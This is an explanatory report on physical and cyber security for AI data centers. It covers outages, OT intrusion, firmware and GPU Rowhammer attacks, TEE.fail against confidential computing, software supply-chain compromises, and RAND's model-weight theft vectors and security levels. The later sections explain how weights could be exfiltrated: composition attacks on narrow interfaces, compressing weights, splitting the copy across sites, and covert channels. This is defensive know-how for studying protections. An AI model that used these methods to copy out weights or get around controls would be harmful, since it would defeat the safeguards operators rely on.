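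The site had two more cooling units than it needed, a design called "N+2", according to de Wet (2025) in *'N+2' data centre cooling outage causes chaos in futures market*. Spare units are little help when one wrong procedure affects the equipment they share, and Data Center Frontier's *2025 Data Center Failures* classes the outage as a single-point failure. Industry executives also blamed old cooling technology and a lack of automation that could override human mistakes, according to a Bloomberg article republished by Carrier Management (2025).

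CME had a backup site near New York but did not use it, because the information it had suggested a short outage. Moving to a backup site is disruptive, so managers will put it off while they expect a quick repair. An attacker could exploit this delay by causing a fault that looked minor at first.

### The fire in Daejeon

South Korea's government ran 709 computer systems at the National Information Resources Service's data center in Daejeon. At about 8:15 p.m. on 26 September 2025, workers were moving lithium-ion UPS batteries from a fifth-floor server room to the basement when one caught fire. Power to the room stayed on until 11:02 p.m. By 6:20 the next morning, operators had shut down every system in the building, and firefighters put the fire out completely that evening. *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026), from the country's National AI Strategy Committee (국가인공지능전략위원회), gives this official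 timeline. Uptime Institute's *South Korean data center fire sparks a stark reminder* (2025) instead places the burning battery in the basement, but in the official account the server room burned out.

The batteries had gone into thermal runaway, in which a cell's heat sets off reactions that produce more heat. The Asia Business Daily's *Financial Services Restored* explains that such batteries also generate oxygen, so the gas system meant to smother a fire had no effect. Firefighters limited their use of water because it could have damaged the computers.

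The fire destroyed 96 systems, and another 551 were shut down to protect them from heat, according to an early count in BEST Magazine's *South Korea data centre fire halts 647 government services*. Before staff could restart anything, they had to repair the air conditioning and, in some rooms, clean dust out of the equipment. Full recovery took 95 days.

The fire also destroyed G-Drive, a file store that 125,000 officials used. It held about 858 terabytes and had no backup because the government treated it as large, slow storage, according to The Asia Business Daily's *We Will Accelerate Recovery"... 858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost*. The Interior Ministry believed all final government reports survived in another system. AI developers face a similar temptation to skip backups, since training data and old checkpoints also fill large, cheap storage that is expensive to duplicate.

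State auditors reported in September 2026 that the contractor had passed the work through another company to two unlicensed firms, which did not cut the power to the battery rack (The Korea Times, *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire*, 2026). Five months earlier, the center had refused a fire inspection on the grounds that its server rooms were a security zone, though the unlicensed workers later got in. The auditors put the damage at 351.1 billion won (about $260 million), including social costs, almost six times the center's own estimate.

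Only 54 of the 709 systems had a disaster-recovery system, and 237 of 690 backups were in the same room as the originals, according to 김 (2026), in *차단 없이 작업·매뉴얼은 PC 속에…국정자원 화재 '총체적 부실'*. The cost of better protection depends on the type. For 2026, the government budgeted 212 billion won to run 13 systems at two sites at once, about 16 billion won each. Copying the data of 121 others to separate storage was budgeted at 94 billion won, less than 1 billion won each, but restoring a service from such a copy is expected to take one to five days. The systems differ in size, so the cost comparison is rough.

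The workers in Daejeon were moving the batteries to keep them away from the servers. Separating them can protect the servers from a battery fire, but the fire can still interrupt service. In 2022, batteries burned in the basement of a data center in Pangyo, near Seoul, and the fire department cut power to the whole building, according to EPRI's *Failure Event*, a record kept by an electricity research institute. The outage took down messaging, payments and other services run by the internet company Kakao.

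### How an intruder could reach the controls

A hacker who gained control of the chillers or switchgear could cause some of the same failures on purpose. An article on the legal site Mondaq warns that tampering with cooling controls could force a shutdown or make GPU clusters overheat. This equipment, known as operational technology (OT), is often easier to attack than the servers.

One reason is that an operator may replace servers every few years but keep a chiller and its controller for decades, long after the manufacturer has stopped issuing security updates. Where updates exist, engineers hesitate to install them because a controller may have to restart and a faulty update could stop the cooling. The American Security Project reports that industrial control software with known flaws is still widely used.

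Manufacturers also want remote access, so that their technicians can diagnose faults without travelling. Someone who steals one technician's password may be able to log in to equipment at many customers' sites. The data center's own managers want temperature and energy figures on their office computers, which requires a connection between the office network and the OT network. Unless that connection is tightly restricted, someone who breaks into an office computer through a fraudulent email may be able to reach the pumps' controls.

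Responsibility for these systems is often unclear. Engineers look after the machinery, IT staff look after the networks, and fewer than half of operators have a dedicated cybersecurity team, according to Uptime Institute's *Data Center Security Survey 2025* (2025).

No intrusion into the power or cooling controls of an AI data center is publicly known. In one of the nearest cases, attackers took over refrigeration controllers at hundreds of French supermarkets in October 2026 and raised the temperature until the stores had to throw away stock, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026). The attack shows that hackers can turn off cooling at many sites, but a supermarket freezer is much simpler than a data center's chillers and probably less well protected.

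Other intruders have entered the utilities that data centers depend on. The American Security Project, a think tank, describes how Volt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, spent ten months inside a small electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts. US officials believe the group wants to be able to disrupt infrastructure in a future conflict. In November 2023, Iranian hackers took over industrial controllers at a water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, and forced its staff to run the system by hand. The think tank also relays a claim that hackers linked to Ukraine's security service virtually destroyed a Russian data center in 2024, but does not suggest that they used its building controls.

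The lack of known cases at AI sites is only weak reassurance. American Security Project notes that US operators rarely disclose physical break-ins because no rule requires them to, and they may disclose intrusions into operational technology (OT) just as rarely.

Operators can limit the damage by separating operational technology from office networks, opening vendor connections only when a technician needs them, and keeping manual controls that work when the computers fail. Staff also have to practise for outages. South Korea's nuclear power company cuts all power to its headquarters without warning to test its recovery site, according to 국가인공지능전략위원회. One reason to run such a test before a data center opens is that few managers would accept it during a long training run.

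### Trespass, arson and violence

In the spring of 2026, someone shot at the home of an Indianapolis official who had supported a local data center. Bloomberg Government presents the shooting as a sign of tension over such projects, but reports neither an arrest nor a proven motive. If the motive was opposition to the data center, the shooter targeted an unguarded person rather than a site that may have had guards.

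Activists in Amsterdam have attacked data center construction sites. In July 2026, members of the environmental group Extinction Rebellion threw balloons filled with an acid mixture at an unfinished Microsoft data center, saying they wanted to corrode its steel and concrete, according to ServerNews' *Экоактивисты забросали кислотными «бомбочками» строящийся ЦОД Microsoft в Нидерландах* (2026). In November, police arrested 150 to 200 people at a Microsoft site in the city on suspicion of trespassing. Police also seized break-in tools and suspected stolen goods and found damage to the site, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hundreds arrested after Microsoft data center protest turns violent*. One group had planned a peaceful protest, and another apparently joined it and broke through the fences.

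An attack on a construction site delays a data center's opening but doesn't interrupt service. If the same attackers got inside the fence of a working data center, they might reach outdoor generators, transformers or cooling units. Fences, guards and cameras help against such intruders, though they are of little use against drones.

There is little evidence of more serious attacks. American Security Project says protesters and anti-AI groups have thrown homemade explosives at generators and other outdoor equipment, but it names no site or date, and its source is a magazine article about police warnings. An arson attack in Poland in September 2026, which led to 85 arrests in Turkey, hit a Starlink satellite station, not a data center, according to DCD's *Turkish police make 85 arrests over last month's arson attack*.

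### Do operators fear physical attack most?

American Security Project also reports that 61 percent of professionals in a 2026 survey by AFCOM, an association of data center professionals, cited physical security as a leading threat, up from 40 percent in 2024 and ahead of ransomware. AFCOM's 2025 results, published through Business Wire, list the 2024 figure under "human threats (internal or external)", and Bloomberg Government describes the 2026 category in the same terms. That category would include an administrator who deletes files from home, so the 61 percent doesn't measure how many people fear a break-in.

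AFCOM's *2026 State of Data Center Executive Summary* (2026) reports the top five concerns that respondents named in 2025. Ransomware came first at 60 percent and human threats second at 57, a gap too small to mean much without knowing how AFCOM chose the respondents. The organisers also have commercial ties to the industry, since a trade show, Data Center World, promotes the summary and the head of a technology vendor provides the analysis. Those ties don't make the answers false, but the survey measures what people in the industry worry about, not how often it happens.

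In an online survey of more than 980 people in mid-2025, Uptime Institute found that faulty software and network settings were the leading cause of the incidents it covered. Its *Global Data Center Survey 2026* (2026) found that fewer operators were having damaging outages, though one outage in ten was still serious or severe and costs were rising. These answers come from the operators themselves, who may not recognise sabotage that looks like an ordinary fault.

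## Can the chips, firmware and cluster software be trusted?

An attacker can control the servers in a data center even when the operator guards the building and keeps its power and cooling running. Each server runs layers of software, each dependent on the one beneath it. If someone has altered the firmware that starts an operating system, security tools inside that operating system may never detect the change.

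### Firmware beneath the operating system

When a server starts, its main processor first runs boot firmware, usually UEFI, from a flash memory chip on the motherboard. This code sets up the hardware, finds the operating system on a disk and starts it. The baseboard management controller (BMC), which administrators use to manage the server remotely, has its own processor and flash memory.

After a break-in, administrators often erase the disks and reinstall the operating system, but this leaves the firmware in flash memory untouched, as does replacing the disks. Malicious boot firmware runs before the new operating system and can alter it as it loads, so the attacker regains control at every restart. Someone who controls the BMC can restart the server from a disk image of their choice and, on many machines, rewrite the boot firmware. To be sure of removing such an attacker, the operator has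 to overwrite the firmware by a route the attacker doesn't control, or replace the board.

In 2019 the US firmware security company Eclypsium tested whether such a change would survive on a rented server after it was returned to IBM's cloud. Its researchers created an extra user account and made a harmless one-bit change to the BMC's firmware, then returned the server and later rented it again. IBM's cleaning process had removed the account but not the firmware change. IBM then began overwriting BMC firmware before giving a server to its next customer.

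Attackers have since exploited a BMC flaw. In March 2025 Eclypsium disclosed that anyone who could reach certain controllers over a network could bypass their login. The flaw, CVE-2024-54085, was in MegaRAC, firmware that AMI supplies to many server makers. AMI issued a fix, but each server maker had to build it into its own products, and operators then had to install it on each machine. In June 2025 the flaw became the first in a BMC to be added to the US cybersecurity agency CISA's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have used. CISA did not identify the attackers or victims, so the listing is not evidence of an attack on an AI cluster.

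Operators can put BMCs on a separate network, as in the management zone that Guo and Tomlinson describe. Manufacturers also sign firmware digitally. Code fixed in the hardware checks the signature on the first stage of the boot process, which checks the next, and so on up to the operating system. This protection can fail if the check is weak. According to a timeline on the security blog Unmitigated Risk, Google found in February 2025 that AMD processors used an insecure method to check microcode updates, which change how a processor carries out instructions. An attacker with administrator rights could therefore load malicious microcode.

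### How a shared server keeps its customers apart

Cloud companies often divide one server among several customers, sometimes by giving each customer a virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer with its own operating system. A program called a hypervisor allocates the server's processor and memory among the virtual machines. An attacker usually needs a flaw in the hypervisor or the hardware to get from one virtual machine to another.

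Containers are a lighter alternative. All the containers on a machine share one kernel, the core of the operating system, and the kernel lets each container see only its own files and programs. Containers start quickly and use little memory, but a flaw in the kernel, or in a privileged tool that sets up containers, can expose every customer on the machine.

GPUs add one more such tool, NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to the host's GPU drivers. In July 2025 the cloud security company Wiz disclosed a flaw in the toolkit, CVE-2025-23266, which it named NVIDIAScape. A part of the toolkit that ran with full privileges outside the container accepted settings from the customer's container image. A malicious image could make the toolkit run the customer's code with control of the whole server, including other customers' data and models. Wiz defined such an image in a three-line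 file, and estimated that the flaw affected 37 percent of cloud environments. NVIDIA fixed it in version 1.17.8. Wiz advised operators not to rely on containers alone to separate customers. Putting each customer's containers inside a virtual machine adds a second barrier.

The software that joins servers into a cluster needs regular patching too. In August 2026, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-830)* (2026) listed flaws in Triton Inference Server, which runs trained models to answer requests, and in Cumulus Linux and NVOS, which run network switches. AhnLab's *NVIDIA (Triton Inference Server) Product Security Update Recommendation for August 2026* (2026) reports that one Cumulus Linux flaw, an error in handling the messages that neighbouring devices exchange about their links, could let an attacker run code on a switch. A week later, the Canadian Centre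 for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-849)* (2026) added Unified Fabric Manager, which administers the fast networks between racks. Containers and virtual machines can't stop an intruder in a switch from interfering with unencrypted traffic, because the switch is outside them.

### Flipping bits in a GPU's memory

Even bug-free software can't isolate customers from each other if one can change another's memory without writing to it. DRAM, the main memory of computers and GPUs, stores each bit as a small electric charge, in rows packed closely together. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program opens one row rapidly and repeatedly, which makes charge leak in the neighbouring rows and can flip the bits stored there. Memory chips track heavily used rows and refresh their neighbours, but the trackers can follow only a few rows at a time, so attackers can overwhelm them with decoy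 rows.

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, produced the first Rowhammer bit flips on a discrete GPU, a decade after researchers learned of the problem on ordinary processors. They used an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card that cloud companies also rent out. In four of its memory banks, a small part of the total, they found eight bits they could flip.

They then tried to damage five image-recognition models. The attacker and victim took turns on the same GPU, as customers do on some cloud services, and the card's error correction was off. The attacker released a block of memory that contained a weak bit, the victim's program stored model weights there, and the attacker flipped the bit. The researchers made 50 attempts for each model with each of four weak bits, shifting the data so that the flip hit a different weight each time, and recorded the worst result.

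Two of the four bit flips ruined every model. The accuracy of the best one, ResNet50, fell from 80 percent to less than 0.1 percent. The other two flips made almost no difference. The effect depended on the bit's position within a weight, which was a 16-bit number with one bit for the sign, five for the exponent, or scale, and ten for the digits. Changing the top exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by 65,536, so a weight of 0.01 becomes about 655, far larger than the numbers the model adds to it. The two harmless flips were among the digits, where they could change a weight by about 6 percent at most.

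Reporting the worst of 50 attempts overstates the effect of a single random flip, but an attacker can keep trying. On average, eight attempts were enough to cut a model's accuracy by more than 99 percent, and all 50 took about half an hour.

Lin and colleagues tested image classifiers, not language models, which are far larger. An operator would also soon notice a model that got nearly everything wrong. A backdoor that changed the model's answers only in chosen cases would be harder to notice, and other researchers have already planted such backdoors by flipping bits on ordinary processors.

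An operator can detect altered weights by regularly calculating a checksum, a short number derived from the data, and comparing it with the correct one. The more general defence is error-correcting code (ECC), extra bits that the memory system uses to detect and repair errors. On the A6000, turning on ECC used 6.5 percent of the memory and slowed AI programs by 3 to 10 percent. NVIDIA advised its customers to turn it on, and TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* explains that they can check the setting through the BMC. Customers can't rely on that check if an attacker controls the BMC.

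### An attack that defeats error correction

Error correction worked against GPUHammer and three more GPU attacks published in 2026, GDDRHammer, GeForge and GPUBreach. Those three could take over the whole computer, but only with error correction off. In August 2026 the Toronto group published a stronger attack, *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026). It opened the important rows far more often than the decoys and produced between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four workstation cards, compared with 16 for GPUHammer.

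The researchers inferred that the GPU stores one byte of check bits for every 16 bytes of data. The GPU can repair one wrong bit in that group, and can detect two but not repair them. Three wrong bits can look exactly like a single error somewhere else, so the GPU changes a fourth bit that was correct and reports the error as repaired. The number of flips matters because when flips are rare, two almost never fall in the same group. With error correction off, the GPUThor team counted 387 groups with two flips and two groups with three in the parts of the four cards they tested.

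The researchers could test the attack with error correction enabled only on the A6000 they owned. They rented the other three cards from a cloud provider that kept error correction disabled and gave customers no way to enable it. On the A6000, they caused about one uncorrectable error an hour, and each one stopped every program on the GPU and forced a reset. If a cloud operator needed about 20 minutes for each recovery, the attacker could keep the machine out of service for about five and a half hours a day. Within 18 hours, the card had also flagged itself as faulty enough to qualify for replacement.

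Lin and colleagues also used the flips to take over the host computer from an ordinary user's program. They corrupted the GPU's page tables, which record where each program's data is stored, so that the program could reach memory that wasn't its own. Finding suitable bits took four days, and gaining access to that memory took less than two minutes more. With two-bit errors, the takeover worked only if the IOMMU, hardware that restricts which parts of the host's memory a device can reach, was off. Some systems leave it off by default. The single three-bit error they found allowed the takeover even with the IOMMU on. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that the attack worked on all four cards with error correction on, but Lin and colleagues demonstrate this only for the A6000.

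The large clusters that train frontier models use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), not the GDDR6 memory in these workstation cards. GPUHammer found no flips on an A100, and GPUThor found none on an A30, both server GPUs with HBM. Several newer GDDR6 cards also showed no flips. Nobody has published a test of this attack on HBM3 or GDDR7, which newer GPUs use. Both types correct some errors inside the memory chip, but researchers have already defeated similar protection in DDR5, the current memory for ordinary servers. The largest training clusters are therefore not known to be vulnerable, but failed attacks on two older cards are weak evidence that the clusters are safe.

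NVIDIA's revised advice is to use error correction together with the IOMMU, watch for unusual errors and review which customers share GPUs, according to a notice from OSG (2026), a group that pools computers for researchers. A driver update alone won't fix the problem. NVIDIA believes a well-configured IOMMU can block the takeover or greatly limit it. That claim fits the two-bit cases better than the three-bit one. Watching for errors also has limits, because the A6000's count of corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand.

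Tenants are safest when they don't share a GPU with strangers. An operator can give each customer a whole card or use MIG, an NVIDIA feature that divides a GPU's memory so that different customers' data never occupy the same memory bank. Exclusive cards make rented computing more expensive, according to The Next Web. Even a customer with an exclusive card can be attacked if a downloaded program or model runs hostile code on it.

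### How confidential computing works

Confidential computing is meant to protect a customer from the server operator as well as from other customers. Suppose a developer wants to run its model on rented servers without letting the operator copy the weights. The developer encrypts the weights before sending them and keeps the key on its own computer.

The rented server's processor creates a protected virtual machine and encrypts everything that this machine writes to memory. The encryption key stays inside the processor, so the operator's administrators get only scrambled data if they inspect the memory from the host operating system.

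The processor then computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded into the protected machine and signs a report containing that fingerprint, a process called attestation. The signing key traces back to the processor's manufacturer, so the developer can check that the report came from a genuine chip. A GPU with this feature produces its own signed report.

Finally, the developer's computer compares the fingerprints with a list of approved configurations. If they match, it sends the decryption key for the weights over a connection that ends inside the protected machine. If an administrator has added a program to copy the weights, the fingerprint changes, and the developer's computer withholds the key.

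Attestation shows which program is running but not whether it has flaws, so an approved program with a serious bug still gets the key. Attestation can also reject working equipment. NVIDIA warned that it had repaired some Hopper GPUs by permanently switching off faulty memory channels, which changed the physical measurements that attestation verifies. With certain driver versions, the repaired GPUs could fail the check.

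Specialists still want more work on hardware security. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society to rank possible work on AI security. They ranked confidential computing fourth in importance and a tamper-proof hardware module for model weights eighth.

### A $1,000 attack on encrypted memory

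In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues broke the guarantees of confidential computing on current Intel and AMD servers. In *TEE.fail*, they placed a small circuit board, called an interposer, between the processor and a memory module and recorded the encrypted data passing through. They built the setup from second-hand parts for less than $1,000, while earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000.

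The recordings were useful because the encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same memory address always produces the same scrambled result. An observer can't read a value directly but can recognise it when it appears again. When a program signs something, it looks up entries in a table, and its choice of entries depends on its secret key. The researchers worked out the key piece by piece by matching each scrambled lookup to a scrambled entry they had recorded earlier.

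The researchers extracted the key used to authenticate attestation reports from a fully updated Intel server. They could then sign a report stating that any program they chose was running under protection, on any machine. They also presented a genuine report from an NVIDIA GPU in another computer as their own. This let them run AI programs unprotected and still pass the checks, without breaking the GPU's own protection.

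They also extracted secret signing keys from a protected machine on AMD's latest server processors, despite a feature AMD had added to counter earlier attacks of this kind. The Hacker News (2025) reports that two other attacks made public shortly before, WireTap and Battering RAM, had targeted the older DDR4 memory. Some attacks don't need hardware access. HyperTheft, a 2024 attack listed in the timeline on Unmitigated Risk, extracted model weights by observing patterns in encrypted data.

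AMD replied that it had no plans to provide a fix, because physical attacks are outside the scope of its protection, and Intel repeated that it also considers them out of scope. Intel has also indicated that a microcode update cannot change the memory encryption in processors it has already sold. The weakness came from a trade-off between the strength of the encryption and the amount of memory it protects. Intel's earlier design for personal computers used stronger encryption but protected at most 512 megabytes, while the server version uses weaker encryption to protect up to a terabyte, enough for a large model.

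### What this means for a rented data center

The manufacturers' position makes sense for a company that runs its own servers in its own guarded building. A tenant's situation is different because the people with physical access work for the data center's operator. Besides physical access, the TEE.fail attack required changing the server's operating system to direct data to the memory module being monitored. An outside thief would find it hard to get access to both the hardware and the operating system, but an operator already has both, and a government that can compel the operator may get them too.

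Confidential computing still protects a tenant against neighbours on the same server, hackers who break in over the network and administrators who can't touch the hardware. It also forces a dishonest operator to tamper with a machine physically, which is slower and easier to catch on camera than copying a file. The Hacker News reported no sign that anyone had used TEE.fail in a real attack. But confidential computing is not a good enough reason for a developer to put its weights on rented servers if it wouldn't otherwise trust the company that runs them.

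A stolen attestation key is also dangerous outside the building it came from. An attacker could buy one server, extract its key at home and then pose as a protected machine in a reputable data center. A developer that accepts any report with a valid Intel signature could be tricked into sending the attacker its decryption key. Chuang and colleagues recommend checking where a machine is, or accepting reports only from particular processors known to be in secure locations. Some cryptocurrency networks that rely on this technology have begun doing this. An AI developer could do the same by recording each processor's identity when the servers are installed, though it would still depend on the operator to keep strangers away from the servers.

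### Tampered chips and boards

Many people and companies may handle a server before it reaches the data center. A factory worker, a shipping company or a repair shop could add a component to a board or load altered firmware. There is good evidence that states do this. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden and published in 2014 described how the US National Security Agency intercepted network equipment on its way to customers, installed surveillance implants and sent the packages on.

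A better-known but much less certain case is Bloomberg Businessweek's 2018 claim that Chinese agents had added tiny spy chips to server boards made by Supermicro. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon denied it, and nobody has publicly produced such a board.

Buyers can detect some tampering. Signature checks and attestation can expose altered firmware. Engineers can compare a few boards from each delivery with a known good one, but inspecting every board in a cluster of tens of thousands of accelerators would be slow and expensive. A malicious change inside a chip is even harder to find, because the buyer can't see the circuits without destroying the chip and may have no trustworthy design to compare them with.

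### Code and models from other people

Attackers can spread altered software much more easily than altered hardware, since one bad package can reach thousands of companies within hours. AI developers build their systems from many public packages, which an installer often fetches automatically.

In late 2022 someone uploaded a malicious package called torchtriton to PyPI, the main public index of Python software. The package had the same name as a component of test versions of the PyTorch library. The installer gave the public index priority over PyTorch's own, so developers received the fake. It collected user names, system settings and files from their home directories and sent them to the attacker, according to *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025).

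In March 2026 attackers compromised the genuine LiteLLM package, which lets programs use many companies' AI models through one interface. The two malicious versions they uploaded to PyPI searched for cloud passwords, access keys and other credentials. PyPI blocked both versions within hours. LiteLLM's maintainers traced the break-in to Trivy, a compromised security scanner that they ran when building their software. LiteLLM was an attractive target because companies often give it the access keys for all the AI services they use.

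Downloaded models can also carry malicious code. A model file should contain little more than numbers, but files in Pickle, a common Python format, can also contain instructions that run as soon as someone opens them. In early 2024, researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. Smith and Ingram note that such files were still appearing there a year later, after the site had introduced protections. The Keras library added a safe mode against a similar problem but still opened files from older versions unsafely.

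Formats that store only numbers and labels, such as safetensors, remove this route, but they don't guarantee that the numbers are safe. Researchers have built models with hidden behaviour that appears only after someone compresses them, a routine step for running models on cheaper hardware.

Smith and Ingram recommend checking digital signatures or checksums, turning on safe loading and testing new models on an isolated machine. A checksum confirms that a file is the one its publisher released, so it doesn't help if an attacker has taken over the publisher's account, as in the LiteLLM case. A company can also specify the exact software versions it uses and wait a few days before accepting new ones. That delay would have kept out the malicious LiteLLM releases, but it also postpones security fixes, so urgent fixes need a faster process.

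## How could a model's weights be stolen, and what would stop it?

An attacker can get into a data center's network through a malicious software package or a firmware flaw, but must then find a copy of the weights, gain the ability to read it and move terabytes of data out of the building. Defenders can stop the theft at any of these steps.

### RAND's 38 methods

RAND's 2024 study, which introduced the five attacker classes, lists 38 attack vectors (methods that could bring a thief closer to the weights) in nine categories.

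| Category | Methods | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Using a known flaw that the operator has not patched, or one that only the attacker knows |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Tricking staff into revealing passwords |
| Undermining access control | 4 | Exploiting a flaw in the login system |
| Bypassing the main defences | 3 | Finding a less protected copy of the weights |
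| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Exploiting flaws in machine-learning software |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Tapping cables, or reading signals that equipment gives off |
| Physical access | 7 | Planting a device, an armed break-in, a military takeover |
| Supply-chain attacks | 3 | Compromising a supplier's equipment or code |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribery, extortion, getting a spy hired |

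RAND included a method if it found evidence that someone had used it against a real system. It also included methods that most of the experts who commented considered new but likely, and a few that several experts said states had used in secret.

Some methods are cheap. A $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a computer. Others exploit software that hasn't been updated. The break-in at LastPass, a company that stores people's passwords, began with a flaw in a media program on an employee's personal computer. A fix had been available for more than two years.

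RAND then asked its experts how feasible each method was for each class of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5. The experts commented on draft scores over several rounds and discussed them at workshops. Most commented on fewer than half of the methods, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so each final score is RAND's judgement of where opinion centred, not a true average.

This process produced the estimates for attacks on machine-learning software, which were under 20 percent for an amateur and over 80 percent for a top state. RAND also found eight methods that were probably infeasible for the three weaker classes of attacker but feasible for states. A company that prepares only for criminals may never have considered them.

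These RAND estimates give the chance of completing one step towards the weights, not of obtaining them. If a theft took three such steps and a state had an 80 percent chance at each, it would have about a 51 percent chance of completing all three. Repeated attempts raise the odds. If ten amateurs each made an independent attempt at one step, with a 20 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 89 percent.

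RAND thinks the scores for states may be too low. Several national security experts told RAND that most of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public. Experts disagreed most about side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signals such as a machine's electromagnetic emissions, and about whether attackers have large stocks of flaws that nobody else knows about.

### Five levels of protection

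RAND used the scores to build its security levels. It assigned defences against each attack method to the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly use that method. Each level also includes all the defences from the levels below it.

| Level | Main protections it adds |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Ordinary cloud data centers, multi-factor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Weights kept only on servers, monitoring of copies, guards, outside security reviews |
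| SL3 | Restricted interfaces to the weights, approval by more than one person, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing, four independent layers |
| SL5 | A completely disconnected network, supervised access for everyone, mathematical checks of key hardware, eight independent layers |

A company can't make up for a gap in one area by spending more in another. Even excellent network security won't stop a thief who carries out a disk. SL2 does not cover insiders, and RAND calls them one of the biggest remaining risks at that level.

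The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top of the scale. Some thought SL3 would stop every attacker, while others thought nothing could seriously hinder a top state. RAND's lists for SL4 and SL5 are therefore compromises between people who disagreed about basic questions.

In 2024 RAND described its lists as neither a complete standard nor a set of rules for companies to comply with. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) has since set out a standard for SL3, the level meant to stop organised criminals and insiders. It contains 262 controls adapted from NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security controls. They address 31 attack methods that RAND considers highly feasible. RAND's goal was for a company to be able to introduce the controls gradually within 6 to 12 months.

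### Fewer copies and fewer readers

The simplest defence is to keep few copies of the weights, on a small number of monitored systems. Training makes this difficult because every checkpoint is another copy. The Foundation for American Innovation found that existing security standards do too little to control access to checkpoints. Some copies may also be kept outside data centers, where a thief would not have to get past the building's security. Lisa Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that is working out how AI developers could reach SL5. In *Security*, a conference talk, Thiergart (2025) said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops.

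The next step is to reduce the number of people who can read the weights. Some of RAND's experts insisted that the weights could not be secure unless that number fell to a few dozen or fewer. Others thought so large a cut was unnecessary or unworkable.

A well-designed interface can settle much of this dispute, because most researchers need only the model's answers or measurements of what happens inside it, rather than the file itself. At SL3, authorised staff work through software that provides these results and makes copying the weights difficult. RAND wants this software to be small and to use as little outside code as possible, so that reviewers can check all of it.

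Even a narrow interface can leak a model's weights. For example, an interface might return the sum of any group of weights but never an individual weight. A researcher could ask for the sum of the first 100 weights and the sum of the first 99, then subtract to get the hundredth. With enough requests, a program could reconstruct the whole model.

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, call this kind of theft a composition attack, because the attacker combines operations that are each permitted. They say current AI chips have no mechanism to prevent it. The chip's firmware could accept operations only in an approved order, or the chip could run only larger blocks of code that reviewers have already checked for leaks. Their draft standard, which the SL5 Task Force published in March 2026, also bans researchers from writing and running code interactively on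 the machines that hold the weights. All code must pass tests and be digitally signed before it runs there.

### Disconnecting the network

Thiergart and colleagues propose developing and running models on an air-gapped network, which has no link to any external network and so is hard for a remote intruder to reach. Within it, more tightly closed areas called weight enclaves would hold the weights and the machines that need direct access to them. Each enclave would have to be in a single building.

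Researchers could still work from a distant office if it met the same physical standards. The connection would pass through two encryption devices in a row, from different manufacturers, so a flaw in one would not expose the traffic.

Theft is still possible with an air gap. Software updates and training data still have to come in, and RAND lists digital access to air-gapped networks among its 38 methods. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think-tank report that draws on 21 security experts, warns that stolen weights could also leave through the management network or a covert channel, a hidden way of sending data. Electromagnetic signals from the equipment could serve as such a channel. Thiergart and colleagues want the racks in weight enclaves shielded to weaken these signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power.

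### How long would it take to get the weights out?

If a thief gets past every other defence, a limit on outgoing data can still slow the theft. A two-terabyte model is 16 trillion bits long. Copying it out would take about 4.4 hours at one gigabit (a billion bits) per second, but about 185 days at one megabit (a million bits) per second.

The limit has to be built into hardware, because an intruder who controls the software could remove a software limit. A hardware limit works even if nobody notices the theft. It also makes the theft harder to hide, because a thief who used only 1 percent of a one-megabit link to avoid attracting attention would need about 50 years to copy the weights.

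But the theft would take 185 days only if the thief sent the full file through one exit. Compressing each weight from 16 bits to 4 first would cut that to 46 days, though the model would usually lose some quality. If the operator kept copies at ten sites, each with its own one-megabit exit, a thief inside all ten could send a different part from each and get the compressed model out in less than five days.

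The limit must also leave room for legitimate work. A token of English text is about four bytes, so one megabit per second can carry about 31,000 tokens per second, enough for about 600 people receiving 50 tokens per second each. A public service with a million people reading at once would need to send 1.6 gigabits per second. At that rate, a thief could copy out all two terabytes in less than three hours.

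RAND's experts disagreed heatedly about this defence. Some considered it extremely useful and almost no burden on legitimate users, while others called it ineffective and harmful. Based on the arithmetic, each side could be right about a different system, because a tight limit suits a model that a few hundred researchers use inside the company but not one that serves the public from a few large sites.

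Thiergart and colleagues designed their standard mainly for internal use. They acknowledge that the limit works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave. To keep the outputs small, an operator could delete the model's written reasoning and send only the final answer, or summarise experimental results before they leave the enclave. The draft does not yet specify the limit.

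A limit on network traffic doesn't apply to disks either. Thiergart and colleagues propose that staff move large amounts of data between enclaves on encrypted storage devices. A thief could carry out a two-terabyte drive in a pocket, but would also need the key to read the weights on it.

A patient attacker may accept the delay, since RAND's two strongest classes of attacker can spend a year or more on one operation. Defenders therefore still have to search for the intruder, and a limit of one megabit per second gives them about six months to do so. The Foundation for American Innovation warns that monitoring methods used on ordinary company networks may not handle the volume of data in an AI data center.

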